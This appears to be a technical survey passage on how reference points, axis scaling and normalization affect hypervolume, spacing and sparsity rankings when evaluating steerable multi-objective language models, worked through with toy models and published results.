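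*APEX* used a lower reference point, based on scores early in training, to analyze training progress. Applying both reference points to the same final scores shows how much the choice affects the hypervolume. The last column below is calculated from the published scores, and both hypervolume columns are in units of 0.00001.

| Model | From the base model | From the early-training point |
|---|---|---|
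| Trained on text only | 0.00 | 19 |
| Trained on human preference only | 1.11 | 66 |
| Fixed weights on all four objectives | 0.41 | 38 |
| APEX | 4.49 | 89 |

The text specialist goes from zero to half the score of the fixed-weight model. APEX's lead over fixed weights drops from 10.9 times to 2.3 times, or, taking the fourth root, from 82% to 24% per objective. The abstract's claim of a large improvement over fixed weights holds from either reference point, but the 10.9 in the paper's conclusion depends heavily on measuring from the base model.

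### What an end point is worth

With two objectives, the reference point affects only the end points' contributions, as long as it lies below all the points. A's middle point adds 20 units for any such reference point, because its neighbours fix the region it alone dominates. The harmlessness-only point adds $3(1 + r)$ and the helpfulness-only point adds $4(1 + r)$. At $r = 0$ these are 3 and 4, and at $r = 5$ they are 18 and 24.

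The reference point therefore determines how much a gain in one objective is worth relative to a loss in the other at each end of the front. Suppose developers retrain A so that its harmlessness-only point moves from (1, 9) to (2, 8), giving up one point of harmlessness for one of helpfulness. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's hypervolume rises from 37 to 38, but with it at (−5, −5), the hypervolume falls from 152 to 148. Training to maximize hypervolume would therefore favor this change in the first case and discourage it in the second.

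Researchers have worked out where a fixed number of points should lie on a known front to maximize hypervolume. *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) proves that on some fronts, the best arrangement doesn't include the ends at any finite distance of the reference point. Many researchers had assumed that placing the reference point slightly beyond the nadir was enough to include them.

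The exchange rate explains why. Let the end point lie a distance $d$ from the reference point on its weak objective, and let it lead its neighbour by $h$ on its strong one. If it moves inward, losing $\varepsilon$ on the strong objective and gaining $\delta$ on the weak one, the hypervolume gains about $\delta h$ and loses about $\varepsilon d$. A larger $d$ increases the loss. But if the front is so steep at its end that $\delta/\varepsilon$ grows without limit as the move shrinks, a small enough move always increases the hypervolume, whatever the value of $d$. One standard test problem has such an end. At its other end, the guarantee that Auger and colleagues derived requires a reference point more than two widths of the front beyond the nadir.

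A language model's front could plausibly be steep near the harmlessness-only end, where putting slightly less weight on harmlessness could turn refusals into answers. When Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun, it refused at the harmlessness-only setting. At equal weights, it listed animals and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. One prompt cannot establish the shape of a front, but if the front is this steep, a model could achieve a high hypervolume without the most cautious setting.

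According to *Hypervolume-based multiobjective optimization* (2012), if some finite reference point can ensure that the ends of the front are included, then one slightly beyond the nadir is enough as the number of points goes to infinity. Because the result holds only in that limit, it is of little help with a sweep of eleven settings.

In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* (2018), Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues proposed that, for small sets, the reference point's distance from the nadir should depend on the number of points. They rescaled each objective so that the front runs from 0 to 1, and considered evenly spaced points on a straight front. Every point contributes the same hypervolume if the reference point lies beyond the nadir by the gap between neighbouring points. With $\mu$ points and two objectives, this margin is $1/(\mu - 1)$ of the front's range.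 The end points contribute less than the others if the margin is smaller, and more if it is larger.

Ishibuchi and colleagues also showed that the choice of reference point matters much more for some fronts than for others. They used an algorithm that maximizes hypervolume to place 50 points on three-objective fronts. On a flat triangular front where each corner is best on two objectives and worst on the third, the arrangement was the same for every reference point from 10% beyond the nadir to nine times the front's range beyond it. On an inverted triangular front, where each corner is best on one objective and worst on the other two, all the points lay inside the front when the reference point was at the nadir. When the reference point was far away, all but one lay on the edges.

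The inverted triangle probably represents a steerable language model better, since a setting that puts all the weight on one objective tends to do well on that objective and badly on the others. The effect also grows with the number of objectives. For 1,001 evenly spread points on a five-objective version of the inverted triangle, a margin of 10% gave every point the same contribution. Each corner point contributed 625 times as much as an interior point with a margin of 50%, and a sixteenth as much with a margin of 5%.

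Including the ends of the front is not always desirable, either. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* compares the sets of points that maximize hypervolume with those that best represent the whole front. It measures representation by the smallest factor $\delta$ such that, for any trade-off on the front, some point in the set at least matches it once both of that point's scores are multiplied by $\delta$. For example, suppose the two scores always multiply to 9 along a front from (1, 9) to (9, 1). If the reference point is at (0.33, 0.33) or lower, the paper's formulas give (1, 9), (3, 3) and (9, 1) as the three points that maximize hypervolume, with a factor of 1.73. Raising the reference point to about (0.69, 0.69) moves the outer points inward to roughly (1.4, 6.2) and (6.2, 1.4) and improves the factor to 1.44, the lowest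 possible with three points.

### Rules for choosing the point

**A fixed origin** is the simplest rule. Huang and colleagues in effect used it in their robot experiments, where every score runs from 0 to 1. Zero is a reasonable choice for a score such as the share of correct answers, because nothing can score lower. Reward model scores usually have no minimum. Developers typically train these models on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the fit to the training data, and zero is arbitrary.

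The origin would be a poor reference point for the experiments by Lee and colleagues because some of the scores are negative. They reported each method's lowest weighted score across the sweep, averaged over five training runs, and on summarization it was below zero for all five methods. A weighted score can be negative only if at least one of the two mean scores is, so a reference point at (0, 0) would typically have excluded at least one setting of every method.

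Lee and colleagues instead based their rule on **the worst observed score**. For each objective, they took the lowest mean score of any method at any setting and subtracted 10% of the range. They added this margin for numerical stability, they said, but it also gives credit to end points whose boxes would otherwise have no area. Pooling the methods also affects the scores. If the evaluator applied the rule to each model separately, A's reference point would be (0.2, 0.2) and B's would be (3.7, 3.7). A would then score 33.4 and B only 5.9, mainly because B's narrower range had moved its own reference point closer.

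For two objectives and eleven settings, Ishibuchi and colleagues also recommend a 10% margin, since $1/(11 - 1) = 0.1$. The match is partly a coincidence, because they measure their margin from the nadir of the front and ignore dominated points. It also doesn't hold for other sweeps. Their formula gives 33% for the thirteen settings and three objectives in one of Lee and colleagues' plots, and 25% for Zhong and colleagues' 715 settings and ten objectives.

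With only three settings, as for A and B, the recommended margin is 50%. This puts the reference point at (−3, −3), where A leads by 100 to 95. A margin of 10%, which also has published support, puts it at (0.2, 0.2), where B leads instead, by 41.2 to 33.4. Margins vary even more in practice. Ishibuchi and colleagues found that different studies of the same test problem had used the nadir itself and points 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% larger.

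*APEX* bases each of its two reference points on an earlier version of the model. It uses the base model for the main results and a point from early in training for the training curves and the tests that remove parts of the method. The paper gives the coordinates and a reason for each choice. With the base model as the reference, hypervolume is easy to read as improvement from training, but a model that does even slightly worse than the base model on any objective scores zero. The early-training point is lower, which avoids this problem for all the models in the table above.

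Tang and colleagues used **random sampling** to set the reference point. They generated random solutions to each problem, kept the non-dominated ones, found their nadir and moved 10% of the range beyond it. Even a weak algorithm should beat random solutions, so its points are likely to count. However, the reference point can lie very far from the good solutions, in which case the best score on each axis matters most. A language model has no exact equivalent of a random solution, since random text would score very badly on most objectives. The base model is a more practical starting point, but it carries the risk of zeros just described.

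### How a failed baseline can change the winner

A rule that sets the reference point from the pooled scores of all methods makes the comparison between any two methods depend on the others. With only A and B, the lowest score on each objective is 1 and the highest is 9, so the rule that Lee and colleagues used puts the reference point at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on both axes. If the evaluator adds a baseline whose training failed and that scores (−5, −5) at every setting, the range grows to 14 and the reference point moves to −5 − 1.4 = −6.4.

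| Methods compared | Reference point | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.2, 0.2) | 33.4 | 41.2 |
| A, B and the failed baseline | (−6.4, −6.4) | 193.2 | 174.6 |

A now beats B, although neither model has changed and every point from both dominates the baseline. A much milder failure would also reverse the ranking, because any baseline that scores below about −0.8 on both objectives moves the reference point past −1.75. A researcher could exploit this by choosing baselines that favour a new method, but the ranking can just as easily reverse by accident when a baseline trains badly.

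Calculating the reference point from non-dominated points alone would solve this problem, because the failed baseline would be excluded. It would not help with a baseline that is excellent on one objective and terrible on the other. For example, a baseline at (−5, 9.1) is non-dominated, since no point of A or B has a harmlessness score above 9. Including it moves the reference point to (−6.4, 0.19), and A again leads, by 91.7 to 86.3.

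Some published rankings are close enough for the choice of reference point to matter. On summarization, Lee and colleagues reported a hypervolume of 1.478 for their method and 1.470 for Bone Soups, a variant of merged specialists. That gap is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.111 between their own runs, so the two are practically tied even without moving the reference point. On the two other pairs of objectives, their method led Bone Soups by 12% and 27%. Leads of that size are harder to reverse, but B's 23% lead over A from (0.2, 0.2) shows that it can happen.

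### Reporting and checking the choice

The easiest remedy is to publish the reference point's coordinates along with the mean scores at every setting. The choice of point is still arbitrary, but readers can then recompute the hypervolume from another one. Without the coordinates, nobody can safely compare hypervolumes between papers, even for the same model and scorers. A rule such as "the worst score minus 10%" gives a different point in each paper unless the papers have the same worst scores.

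Researchers can also fix the point before they see any results, for example at the bottom of a bounded scale or a set distance below the base model. New baselines then cannot move it, but researchers have to guess how bad a score could be. If they set the point too high, results that score below it on any objective contribute nothing. If they set it too low, the end points of the front largely determine the comparison. A fixed point can also become less suitable as models improve, since better scores lie further from it.

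Another option is to keep the pooled rule and recalculate the ranking with each baseline left out in turn. This requires no new model responses, only five extra calculations for five methods, and it would reveal the reversal between A and B. However, it only tests sensitivity to the baselines in the study, so a ranking that stays the same throughout can still change with a different margin.

Repeating the ranking over a range of reference points is more thorough. With two objectives, this takes little work, because the formula for a distant reference point gives the exact distance at which two models swap ranks. The evaluator needs only each model's best score on each axis and its hypervolume from one point below all the scores. B leads A until the sum of the reference point's two coordinates falls to −3.5, and A leads below that. Reference points close enough to exclude some scores need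 separate calculations.

The work grows with the number of objectives, since the evaluator may want to move each coordinate separately and exact hypervolumes take longer to compute. Someone also has to decide which reference points are reasonable, because otherwise almost any pair of crossing fronts could give an unclear result. A sensible range might run from the nadir to the largest margin given by a published rule, which for A and B means from (1, 1) to (−3, −3). The ranking of the two models reverses within that range, so a paper that reported results across the range could not name a winner on hypervolume.

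## Axis scaling and transformed scores

The units on each axis are often as arbitrary as the reference point. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the scores from the reward models they had trained by five to match the scale of a published model. Other papers plot classifier outputs, accuracies or win rates. Some indicators rank models the same way after a change of units, but others can reverse the ranking.

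### Multiplying or shifting an axis

Suppose an evaluator replaces every helpfulness score $x$ with $ax + b$, where $a$ is positive, and changes the reference point's helpfulness coordinate in the same way. In the two-objective formula for hypervolume, the width of each slice becomes

$$(ax_i + b) - (ax_{i-1} + b) = a(x_i - x_{i-1}),$$

and its height stays the same. The constant $b$ cancels, so the hypervolume is $a$ times as large. With more objectives, the evaluator can cut the region into slabs along whichever axis has changed. Every slab becomes $a$ times as thick and keeps its cross-section, so the result is the same. Changing all $k$ axes by factors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ multiplies the hypervolume by $a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$.

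Multiplying one axis by a constant multiplies every model's hypervolume by the same factor, so the ranking and the percentage differences stay the same. For example, multiplying helpfulness by five raises A's hypervolume from 37 to 185 and B's from 44 to 220. B's lead grows from 7 to 35 units but is still 19%.

Any transformation applied to an axis must also be applied to the reference point's coordinate on that axis. If the evaluator adds 2 to every score but leaves the reference point at (0, 0), the effect is the same as moving the reference point to (−2, −2), and A beats B by 77 to 76. Multiplying the scores on an axis without moving the reference point is safe only if the reference point's coordinate on that axis is zero. With the reference point at (1, 1), B leads A by 55%, but multiplying helpfulness by five without moving the reference point cuts the lead to 36%.

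Egele, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives*, called hypervolume extremely sensitive to poor scaling. They were tuning machine learning models for goals such as low error and short training time, and warned that the objective with the largest scale can hide improvements in the others. The proof above shows that a difference in units alone can't cause this. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds makes every hypervolume 1,000 times as large, so a 1% improvement is still 1%. Their concern about outliers is better founded. In one of their examples, a few very bad runs stretched the plot so far that most of the hypervolume was empty space between the plot's worst corner and the front.

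### Distances and weighted sums

Distance-based indicators are less robust to rescaling because a distance sums squared differences across axes. One such indicator is spacing, the standard deviation of each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, where a lower value means the points are more evenly spaced. Multiplying helpfulness by five makes its squared differences 25 times as large, which reverses the ranking of A and B on spacing.

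| Helpfulness scores | A | B | More evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0 | B |
| Multiplied by five | 0.18 | 2.20 | A |

In the original units, B's two gaps are equally long, since one spans 2 in helpfulness and 1 in harmlessness and the other spans the reverse. After the change, they measure 10.0 and 5.4. Both of A's gaps span 4 in helpfulness in the original units, so they become almost equal, at 20.2 and 20.6.

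Distances to a reference front also depend on how each axis is scaled. A point that falls 2 units short of the front on helpfulness is closer than one that falls 3 units short on harmlessness. Multiplying the helpfulness scores by five changes the shortfalls to 10 and 3, so the second point becomes the closer one. Multiplying every axis by the same factor doesn't change which point is closer, because all distances change in proportion.

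Changing the units of an axis has the same effect on an inner product as changing its weight. Suppose helpfulness is the first of two scores. At equal weights, a model that scored (4, 7) has an inner product of 5.5, and one that scored (9, 1) has 5. If helpfulness is multiplied by five, the values become 13.5 and 23. Helpfulness now has five-sixths of the weight, although the user asked for an even balance. Adding a constant to an axis is safer because it raises every model's average inner product by the same amount, provided all the models ran at the same weights.

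Adding a constant to one objective's scores can change which model has the better lowest weighted score in a sweep, the measure Lee and colleagues use to show how well a model serves its worst-served user. B's lowest is 6 and A's is 5.5. Adding 5 to all helpfulness scores raises B's lowest to 7 and A's to 8, so A now looks better. B's lowest score now comes from the harmlessness-only setting, where helpfulness has no weight, so the extra 5 doesn't raise it.

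The following table gives the results for each indicator, assuming that any reference point or reference front changes along with the axis.

| Indicator | One axis multiplied by a positive constant | Constant added to one axis | Non-linear change that preserves order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Same ranking and ratios | Same value | Ranking can reverse |
| Spacing and sparsity | Ranking can reverse | Same value | Ranking can reverse |
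| Distance to a reference front | Ranking can reverse | Same value | Ranking can reverse |
| Span of one objective | Same ranking and ratios | Same value | Ranking can reverse |
| Average inner product | Ranking can reverse | Same ranking | Ranking can reverse |
| Coverage, count of non-dominated points, reversals | Same value | Same value | Same value |

The indicators in the last row are unaffected by every change in the table because they depend only on which of two scores is higher. If $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(u) \geq g(v)$ exactly when $u \geq v$, so no dominance relation changes. Egele and colleagues used this to prove that the same points stay non-dominated. A tolerance can make an indicator depend on the scores' units again. For example, Karouzos and Aletras count a reversal only if the score falls by more than 0.000001, although a threshold that small will rarely matter.

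### Non-linear changes

A transformation that preserves the order of the scores but stretches some parts of an axis more than others can reverse a hypervolume ranking. For example, taking the cube root of every score keeps the reference point at (0, 0) and preserves all dominance relations, but A's hypervolume becomes 3.74 and B's becomes 3.61, so A now ranks above B.

Taking the cube root of each side of a box also takes the cube root of its area. B's middle box originally has an area of 36, four times the area of A's harmlessness-only box, which is 9. After the transformation, the areas are 3.30 and 2.08, a ratio of only 1.6. The transformation favours A because it reduces the penalty for a low score on one objective. Even square roots put A ahead, by 0.1%.

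*Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a paper on choosing which expensive experiments to run next, also objects to hypervolume because increasing transformations of the objectives can change which set has the higher hypervolume, even though they don't change which solutions are Pareto-optimal. The paper proposes a generalized hypervolume, which rewrites the indicator as an average and weights its parts differently. This makes the weighting adjustable, but someone still has to choose it.

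This problem arises with language models in practice because a classifier's output can be plotted as either a probability $p$ or a logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Lee and colleagues used logits for humour and for the faithfulness of summaries. An increase from 0 to 2 in logits raises the probability from 50% to 88%, but an increase from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. If the height of the region is the same, the two improvements add equal hypervolume in logits, but in probabilities the first adds about 25 times as much as the second.

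Suppose the scores of A and B were logits with 5 added. In logits, with the reference point at −10 on both axes, A leads by 152 to 139. In probabilities, with the reference point at zero, B leads by 0.61 to 0.38. A logit of −10 is a probability of 0.005%, so the two reference points are almost equivalent, and the change of scale causes the reversal.

Transforming individual response scores before averaging them can change even which models dominate others. Suppose half of one model's responses have a harmlessness logit of 10 and the other half have −2, while all of a second model's responses have a logit of 3. The first model has the higher mean logit, 4 against 3, but its mean probability is only 0.56, against 0.95 for the second. The guarantees for coverage, non-dominated points and reversals therefore apply to transformations of the mean scores. Multiplying scores by a constant or adding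 a constant to them gives the same result before or after averaging.

A win rate, the share of a model's responses that a judge prefers to a competitor's, can't be calculated from mean rewards. A large improvement on a few prompts can raise the mean reward a lot while barely raising the win rate. A paper that switches from rewards to win rates is therefore measuring something different, and the models' ranking by hypervolume could change even if both scorers were perfect.

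### Rescaling during training

Rescaling rewards during training can also change the resulting model. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Zhong and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.02. Multiplying the rewards by five while keeping that coefficient has roughly the same effect as cutting the coefficient to 0.004, so the model is freer to change. They said that the larger rewards also made training easier.

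If the objectives have different scales, the training weights don't reflect how much each objective influences training. MO-ODPO, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce, generates pairs of responses and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. Without rescaling, the reward that varies most determines which response scores higher, whatever the user's weights, so MO-ODPO first rescales each reward to run from about 0 to 1.

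For every prompt, Karouzos and Aletras generated eight responses and standardized their rewards on each objective by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The table compares hypervolumes with and without this step for one base model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Task | Standardized rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| Mathematics with formatting instructions | 0.810 | 0.759 |
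| Rewriting comments to hide personal details | 0.386 | 0.438 |

Standardization helped with all four base models on helpfulness and harmlessness, two of four on mathematics, and neither of the two tested on rewriting. Karouzos and Aletras suggested a reason for the mixed results in mathematics, where both rewards already lay between 0 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to deviations on an objective that varies little within a group. If one of eight answers is wrong, it gets a standardized score of −2.5, but if four are wrong, each gets −0.9. Standardizing can therefore shift the balance between objectives even when their units already match.

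### Normalizing scores for evaluation

**Min–max scaling** is the simplest way to put objectives in the same units before calculating an indicator. It subtracts the lowest score on each objective and divides by the range, so that scores run from 0 to 1. In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) used it when comparing ways to adapt a model to users with only 20 examples each. They then measured hypervolume from the origin.

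Measuring from the origin after min–max scaling is the same as placing the reference point at the worst observed scores, so a failed baseline can again change the winner. With only A and B in the pool, both axes run from 1 to 9 and B leads by 0.48 to 0.31. Adding the baseline that scored (−5, −5) puts A ahead by 0.78 to 0.71.

A high outlier can mislead readers about distances without affecting the hypervolume ranking, while a low outlier can affect both. Suppose one setting of a baseline scored (1, 41), perhaps because the model had learned to exploit the harmlessness scorer. The harmlessness range would grow from 8 to 40, and the hypervolumes of A and B would both shrink to a fifth, leaving their ratio unchanged. But dividing harmlessness by 40 and helpfulness by 8 would make helpfulness differences count five times as much as equal harmlessness differences, which would reverse the ranking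 on spacing.

**Standardization** subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed across all the points in the comparison. An outlier affects the standard deviation less than it affects the range. If one of $n$ points lies a large distance $D$ from the rest, the range is at least $D$, but the standard deviation is only about $D/\sqrt{n}$. The main problem for hypervolume is that standardized scores have no natural lower limit. If the reference point is set at zero, the average score, A has a hypervolume of zero because none of its points is above average on both objectives. The evaluator therefore has to choose a lower reference point, a choice that normalization seemed to avoid.

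**Ranks** replace each score with its position among all observed scores. Egele and colleagues used the share of observed scores no larger than the given score, which always lies between 0 and 1. They preferred this to a logarithmic version of min–max scaling, which was still sensitive to outliers. With ranks, a baseline that scores −5,000 has the same effect as one that scores −5.

However, ranks depend on which methods are compared. Among the six points of A and B, the hypervolume computed on ranks is 0.56 for B and 0.47 for A. Adding three settings of a failed baseline moves every other point up three places, and A then leads by 0.77 to 0.73. Ranks also discard the size of each gap, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5 if no other score lies between.

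Ranks may be better suited to training, where the aim is to balance objectives and no reader has to interpret the result. Lee and colleagues used a smoothed rank to decide which preference weights to train on, so that an objective with larger numerical values would not dominate the choice. Replacing the smoothed rank with min–max scaling made little difference to their fronts.

Scaling scores with fixed constants for evaluation prevents a new baseline from changing another method's value, and readers can undo the conversion. Karouzos and Aletras converted every helpfulness and harmlessness score $s$ to $(s + 9)/18$ before calculating hypervolume from (0, 0). This gives the same result as calculating the hypervolume of the raw scores from (−9, −9) and dividing by 324. The constants still determine the reference point, so they need as much justification as any other choice of reference point.

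### Comparing and averaging hypervolumes

A raw hypervolume means little outside the experiment that produced it. For example, three papers have measured the hypervolume of Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, on helpfulness and harmlessness, alongside that of specialist models merged by simple averaging.

| Source | Scores | Panacea | Merged specialists | Panacea's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
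| Zhong and colleagues | Rewards, after the fivefold scaling | 915 | 517 | 77% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Accuracy at picking the better of two responses | 0.322 | 0.319 | 1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Raw rewards from different scorers | 7.717 | 8.790 | −12% |
| Karouzos and Aletras, Qwen3.5-9B | Rewards converted with fixed constants | 0.691 | 0.743 | −7% |

The value of 915 is about 2,800 times 0.322, but this does not mean that one model is 2,800 times better. If the fivefold scaling applied to both axes, removing it would reduce 915 to 36.6 and 517 to 20.7, leaving the lead at 77%.

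Within each row, the two methods share the same scorers, units and reference point, so their ranking is meaningful. The percentages are harder to compare between rows because the experiments used different base models, data and reference points, and the later papers had to adapt or reimplement Panacea. Any of these differences could have caused the change from a lead to a deficit.

Units can also vary within one results table. For the accuracy experiment, Zhong and colleagues reported a spacing of 2.51 for Panacea and 2.88 for the merged specialists. Accuracies between 0 and 1 can't produce such values, because with two objectives no two points can be more than 1.41 apart, which limits spacing to 0.71. The spacing figures must be in smaller units than the hypervolumes, perhaps percentage points.

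One experiment added conciseness as a third objective, with a unit the researchers chose. A response scored the maximum of 4 if it had at most 50 tokens, and lost one point for every further 50. Merged specialists had a spacing of 65.15 and Panacea 65.78. This gap is so small that deducting a point for every 100 tokens instead could plausibly reverse it. A pure change of units would not affect Panacea's 26% lead in hypervolume.

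Averaging raw hypervolumes across tasks gives the most influence to the task with the largest units. For the two experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the averages are 458 for Panacea and 259 for the merged specialists, almost exactly half of their hypervolumes in the reward-based experiment. Doubling the specialists' hypervolume in the accuracy experiment would raise their average by only 0.16.

Averaging ratios works better because units cancel within each task. The geometric mean, which is 1.34 for ratios of 1.77 and 1.01, gives a consistent answer whichever method is the baseline. It still depends on the reference points and on any non-linear changes to the scores. Tasks with more objectives also tend to have larger ratios.

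Normalized hypervolumes are safer to average if they all use the same normalization. Yang and colleagues averaged normalized hypervolumes over groups of users with similar priorities. On one dataset with eight groups, their method scored 0.48 and the best baseline scored 0.41. If each group had its own minimum and maximum, the same gain of 0.07 could represent a large improvement in raw scores for one group and a tiny one for another.

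## Spacing and sparsity

Hypervolume can reward points that bunch together, so papers on steerable models often add spacing and sparsity to check how evenly the points lie along the front. Lower is better for both. They depend only on the distances between a model's own points, so worsening every point's scores by the same amount would leave both unchanged.

### The formulas

Jason Schott proposed spacing in a 1995 thesis at MIT on fault-tolerant design. As a formula, this standard deviation of nearest-neighbour distances is

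$$\text{Spacing} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}, \qquad d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \rho(p_i, p_j).$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from point $p_i$ to its nearest neighbour, $N$ is the number of points, $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the $d_i$, and $\rho$ is usually straight-line distance. Model A's middle point is 5 from its harmlessness-only point and 6.40 from its helpfulness-only point. The three nearest-neighbour distances are therefore 5, 5 and 6.40, and the spacing is 0.66. Every point in B is 2.24 from its nearest neighbour, so B's spacing is 0.

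Sparsity is the mean squared distance between adjacent points. The evaluator sorts the points along the front, so that $p_{(i)}$ and $p_{(i+1)}$ are neighbours. Zhong and colleagues also divide by the number of objectives, $m$:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{m(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lVert p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)}\rVert^2.$$

For A this is (25 + 41)/4 = 16.5, and for B it is (5 + 5)/4 = 2.5. B looks better on both indicators.

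Papers differ in how they calculate sparsity and spacing. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the division by $m$, which doubles every sparsity value when there are two objectives. For spacing, *MOCSA* (2012), a paper on an optimization algorithm, uses city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each objective. *A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* also uses city-block distance but divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$.

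| Indicator | Version | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Straight-line distance, divided by $N$ | 0.66 | 0 |
| Spacing | City-block distance, divided by $N$ | 0.94 | 0 |
| Spacing | City-block distance, divided by $N-1$ | 1.15 | 0 |
| Sparsity | Divided by $m$ | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | Not divided by $m$ | 33 | 5 |

The divisors don't affect a ranking if every model has the same number of points, but the choice of distance can. Suppose one step along a front gains 4 on helpfulness and loses 2 on harmlessness, and the next gains 3 and loses 3. The two steps have the same city-block distance but different Euclidean distances.

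The order of the points matters more. Zhong and colleagues sort them by position on the front, while Xie and colleagues sort them by preference weight. If A's equal and helpfulness-only settings swapped outputs, sorting by position would not reveal the mistake. Sorting by weight would raise A's undivided sparsity from 33 to 84.5, because the path would run from one end of the front to the other and then back to the middle.

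With three objectives, the points on the front have no natural order. For example, if an evaluator lists the weights in steps of 0.2, (0.2, 0, 0.8) comes right after (0, 1, 0). The formula would treat these settings as neighbours even though they could lie on opposite sides of the front.

### Why a narrow front scores well

Zhong and colleagues say that a smaller sparsity means more evenly distributed points. That is only partly true. If $g$ stands for the distance between adjacent points, then

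$$\text{mean of } g^2 = (\text{mean of } g)^2 + \text{variance of } g,$$

and only the variance measures unevenness. For A, the mean squared distance of 33 consists of 32.5 from the average length of the steps and 0.5 from the difference between them. Nearly all of A's sparsity therefore comes from having long steps.

Long steps are unavoidable when a few points cover a wide front. If the two ends are a distance $D$ apart, the $N-1$ steps between them must average at least $D/(N-1)$, so sparsity is at least $D^2/(m(N-1)^2)$. A's ends are 11.3 apart, so its minimum sparsity is 16, close to its actual sparsity of 16.5. Even with equal steps, A would score much worse than B, whose ends are only 4.2 apart.

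Spacing and sparsity are both biased against wider fronts. Doubling the size of a front without changing its shape doubles its spacing and quadruples its sparsity, even though a user would normally prefer the wider range of choices, at least if the scores in the middle were equally good.

In the extreme case, a model returns the same point, say (6, 6), for every setting of the preference weights. All the distances are 0, so it gets a perfect 0 on both indicators. It ties with B on spacing and beats it on sparsity, although nobody can steer it. Removing duplicate points first would leave a single point, for which neither formula is defined. But this check can easily fail because sampled responses vary a little from run to run. Eleven points that differ only by noise would all remain and still score close to 0.

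A front with only two points also has a spacing of exactly 0, because each point is the other's nearest neighbour. Xie and colleagues report such a case for answers to long questions, where they traded factuality against relevance. The MORLHF baseline, which trains a separate model for each weighting, produced a front with only two points. It had the lowest spacing in the table, 0.00, and the lowest hypervolume, probably because it had so few points.

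On factuality and completeness, the same baseline again had a two-point front, but its spacing was 0.03. Two points can't produce that value, so the calculation must have included at least one dominated setting. Papers rarely state whether they use every setting or only the front, and the choice can change the result.

### Gaps between clusters

Spacing can also miss a large hole in the front. Suppose a model has four settings that score (1, 9), (1.5, 8.5), (8.5, 1.5) and (9, 1). Each point is 0.71 from its nearest neighbour, so the spacing is 0. The formula ignores the gap of 9.9 between the two clusters because no point's nearest neighbour is on the other side. A user who wants a balance still has to choose between a very cautious assistant and a very permissive one.

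Sparsity does include the gap. The four points score 16.5, compared with 7.1 if they were evenly spaced between the same ends. However, A also scores 16.5, even though it has a usable compromise at (5, 6). A reader therefore can't tell from sparsity alone whether a front has one huge gap or a few fairly long steps.

Zhong and colleagues' experiment with conciseness as an added third objective may show the same weakness in practice. In their plot of 21 settings for each method, most of the Rewarded Soups points cluster in one corner while the Panacea points are spread out, yet the two methods had almost equal spacing. Clustered points all have close neighbours, so their nearest-neighbour distances can be similar even when much of the front is empty. Sparsity matched the plot better, at 212 for Rewarded Soups and 48 for Panacea.

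### Published results

The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment in *Bone Soups* provides the clearest evidence that these indicators can favour worse fronts. Xie and colleagues compared four methods on Llama 2 7B: Rewarded Soups, Bone Soup, MOD and Rewards-in-Context. Unlike Rewarded Soups, Bone Soup merges models that were each trained on a mixture of the objectives. MOD combines the specialists' next-token predictions during generation. Rewards-in-Context writes the desired scores into the prompt.

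| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Sparsity (lower is better) | Spacing (lower is better) | Points on the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 11 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 11 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 11 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 8 |

Rewards-in-Context has the best sparsity and spacing but by far the worst hypervolume. Bone Soup has the best hypervolume but the worst sparsity and spacing. Apart from the ties between MOD and Rewarded Soups, sparsity and spacing each rank the methods in the opposite order to hypervolume.

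On Reddit post summarization, Rewards-in-Context had the highest hypervolume (1.23) but the worst sparsity (0.39) and spacing (0.08). Rewarded Soups showed the reverse, with the lowest hypervolume (0.61) and the best sparsity (0.17) and spacing (0.01). The pattern was weaker for helpfulness and humour, where Rewards-in-Context had both the worst hypervolume and the worst spacing, so a low hypervolume doesn't guarantee good sparsity and spacing.

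Zhong and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, which used two base models, also gave mixed results.

| Base model | Method | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Rewarded Soups | 517 | 7,393 | 330 |
| Llama 1 | Panacea | 915 | 2,759 | 207 |
| Llama 2 | Rewarded Soups | 519 | 890 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | Panacea | 840 | 5,333 | 276 |

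Panacea has a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on both base models, but its sparsity and spacing are better on only one of them and worse on Llama 2. Rewarded Soups has almost the same hypervolume on both models, while its sparsity is lower by a factor of eight on Llama 2. Zhong and colleagues wrote that their table clearly demonstrates Panacea's dominance, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 2 results unless sparsity and spacing matter little.

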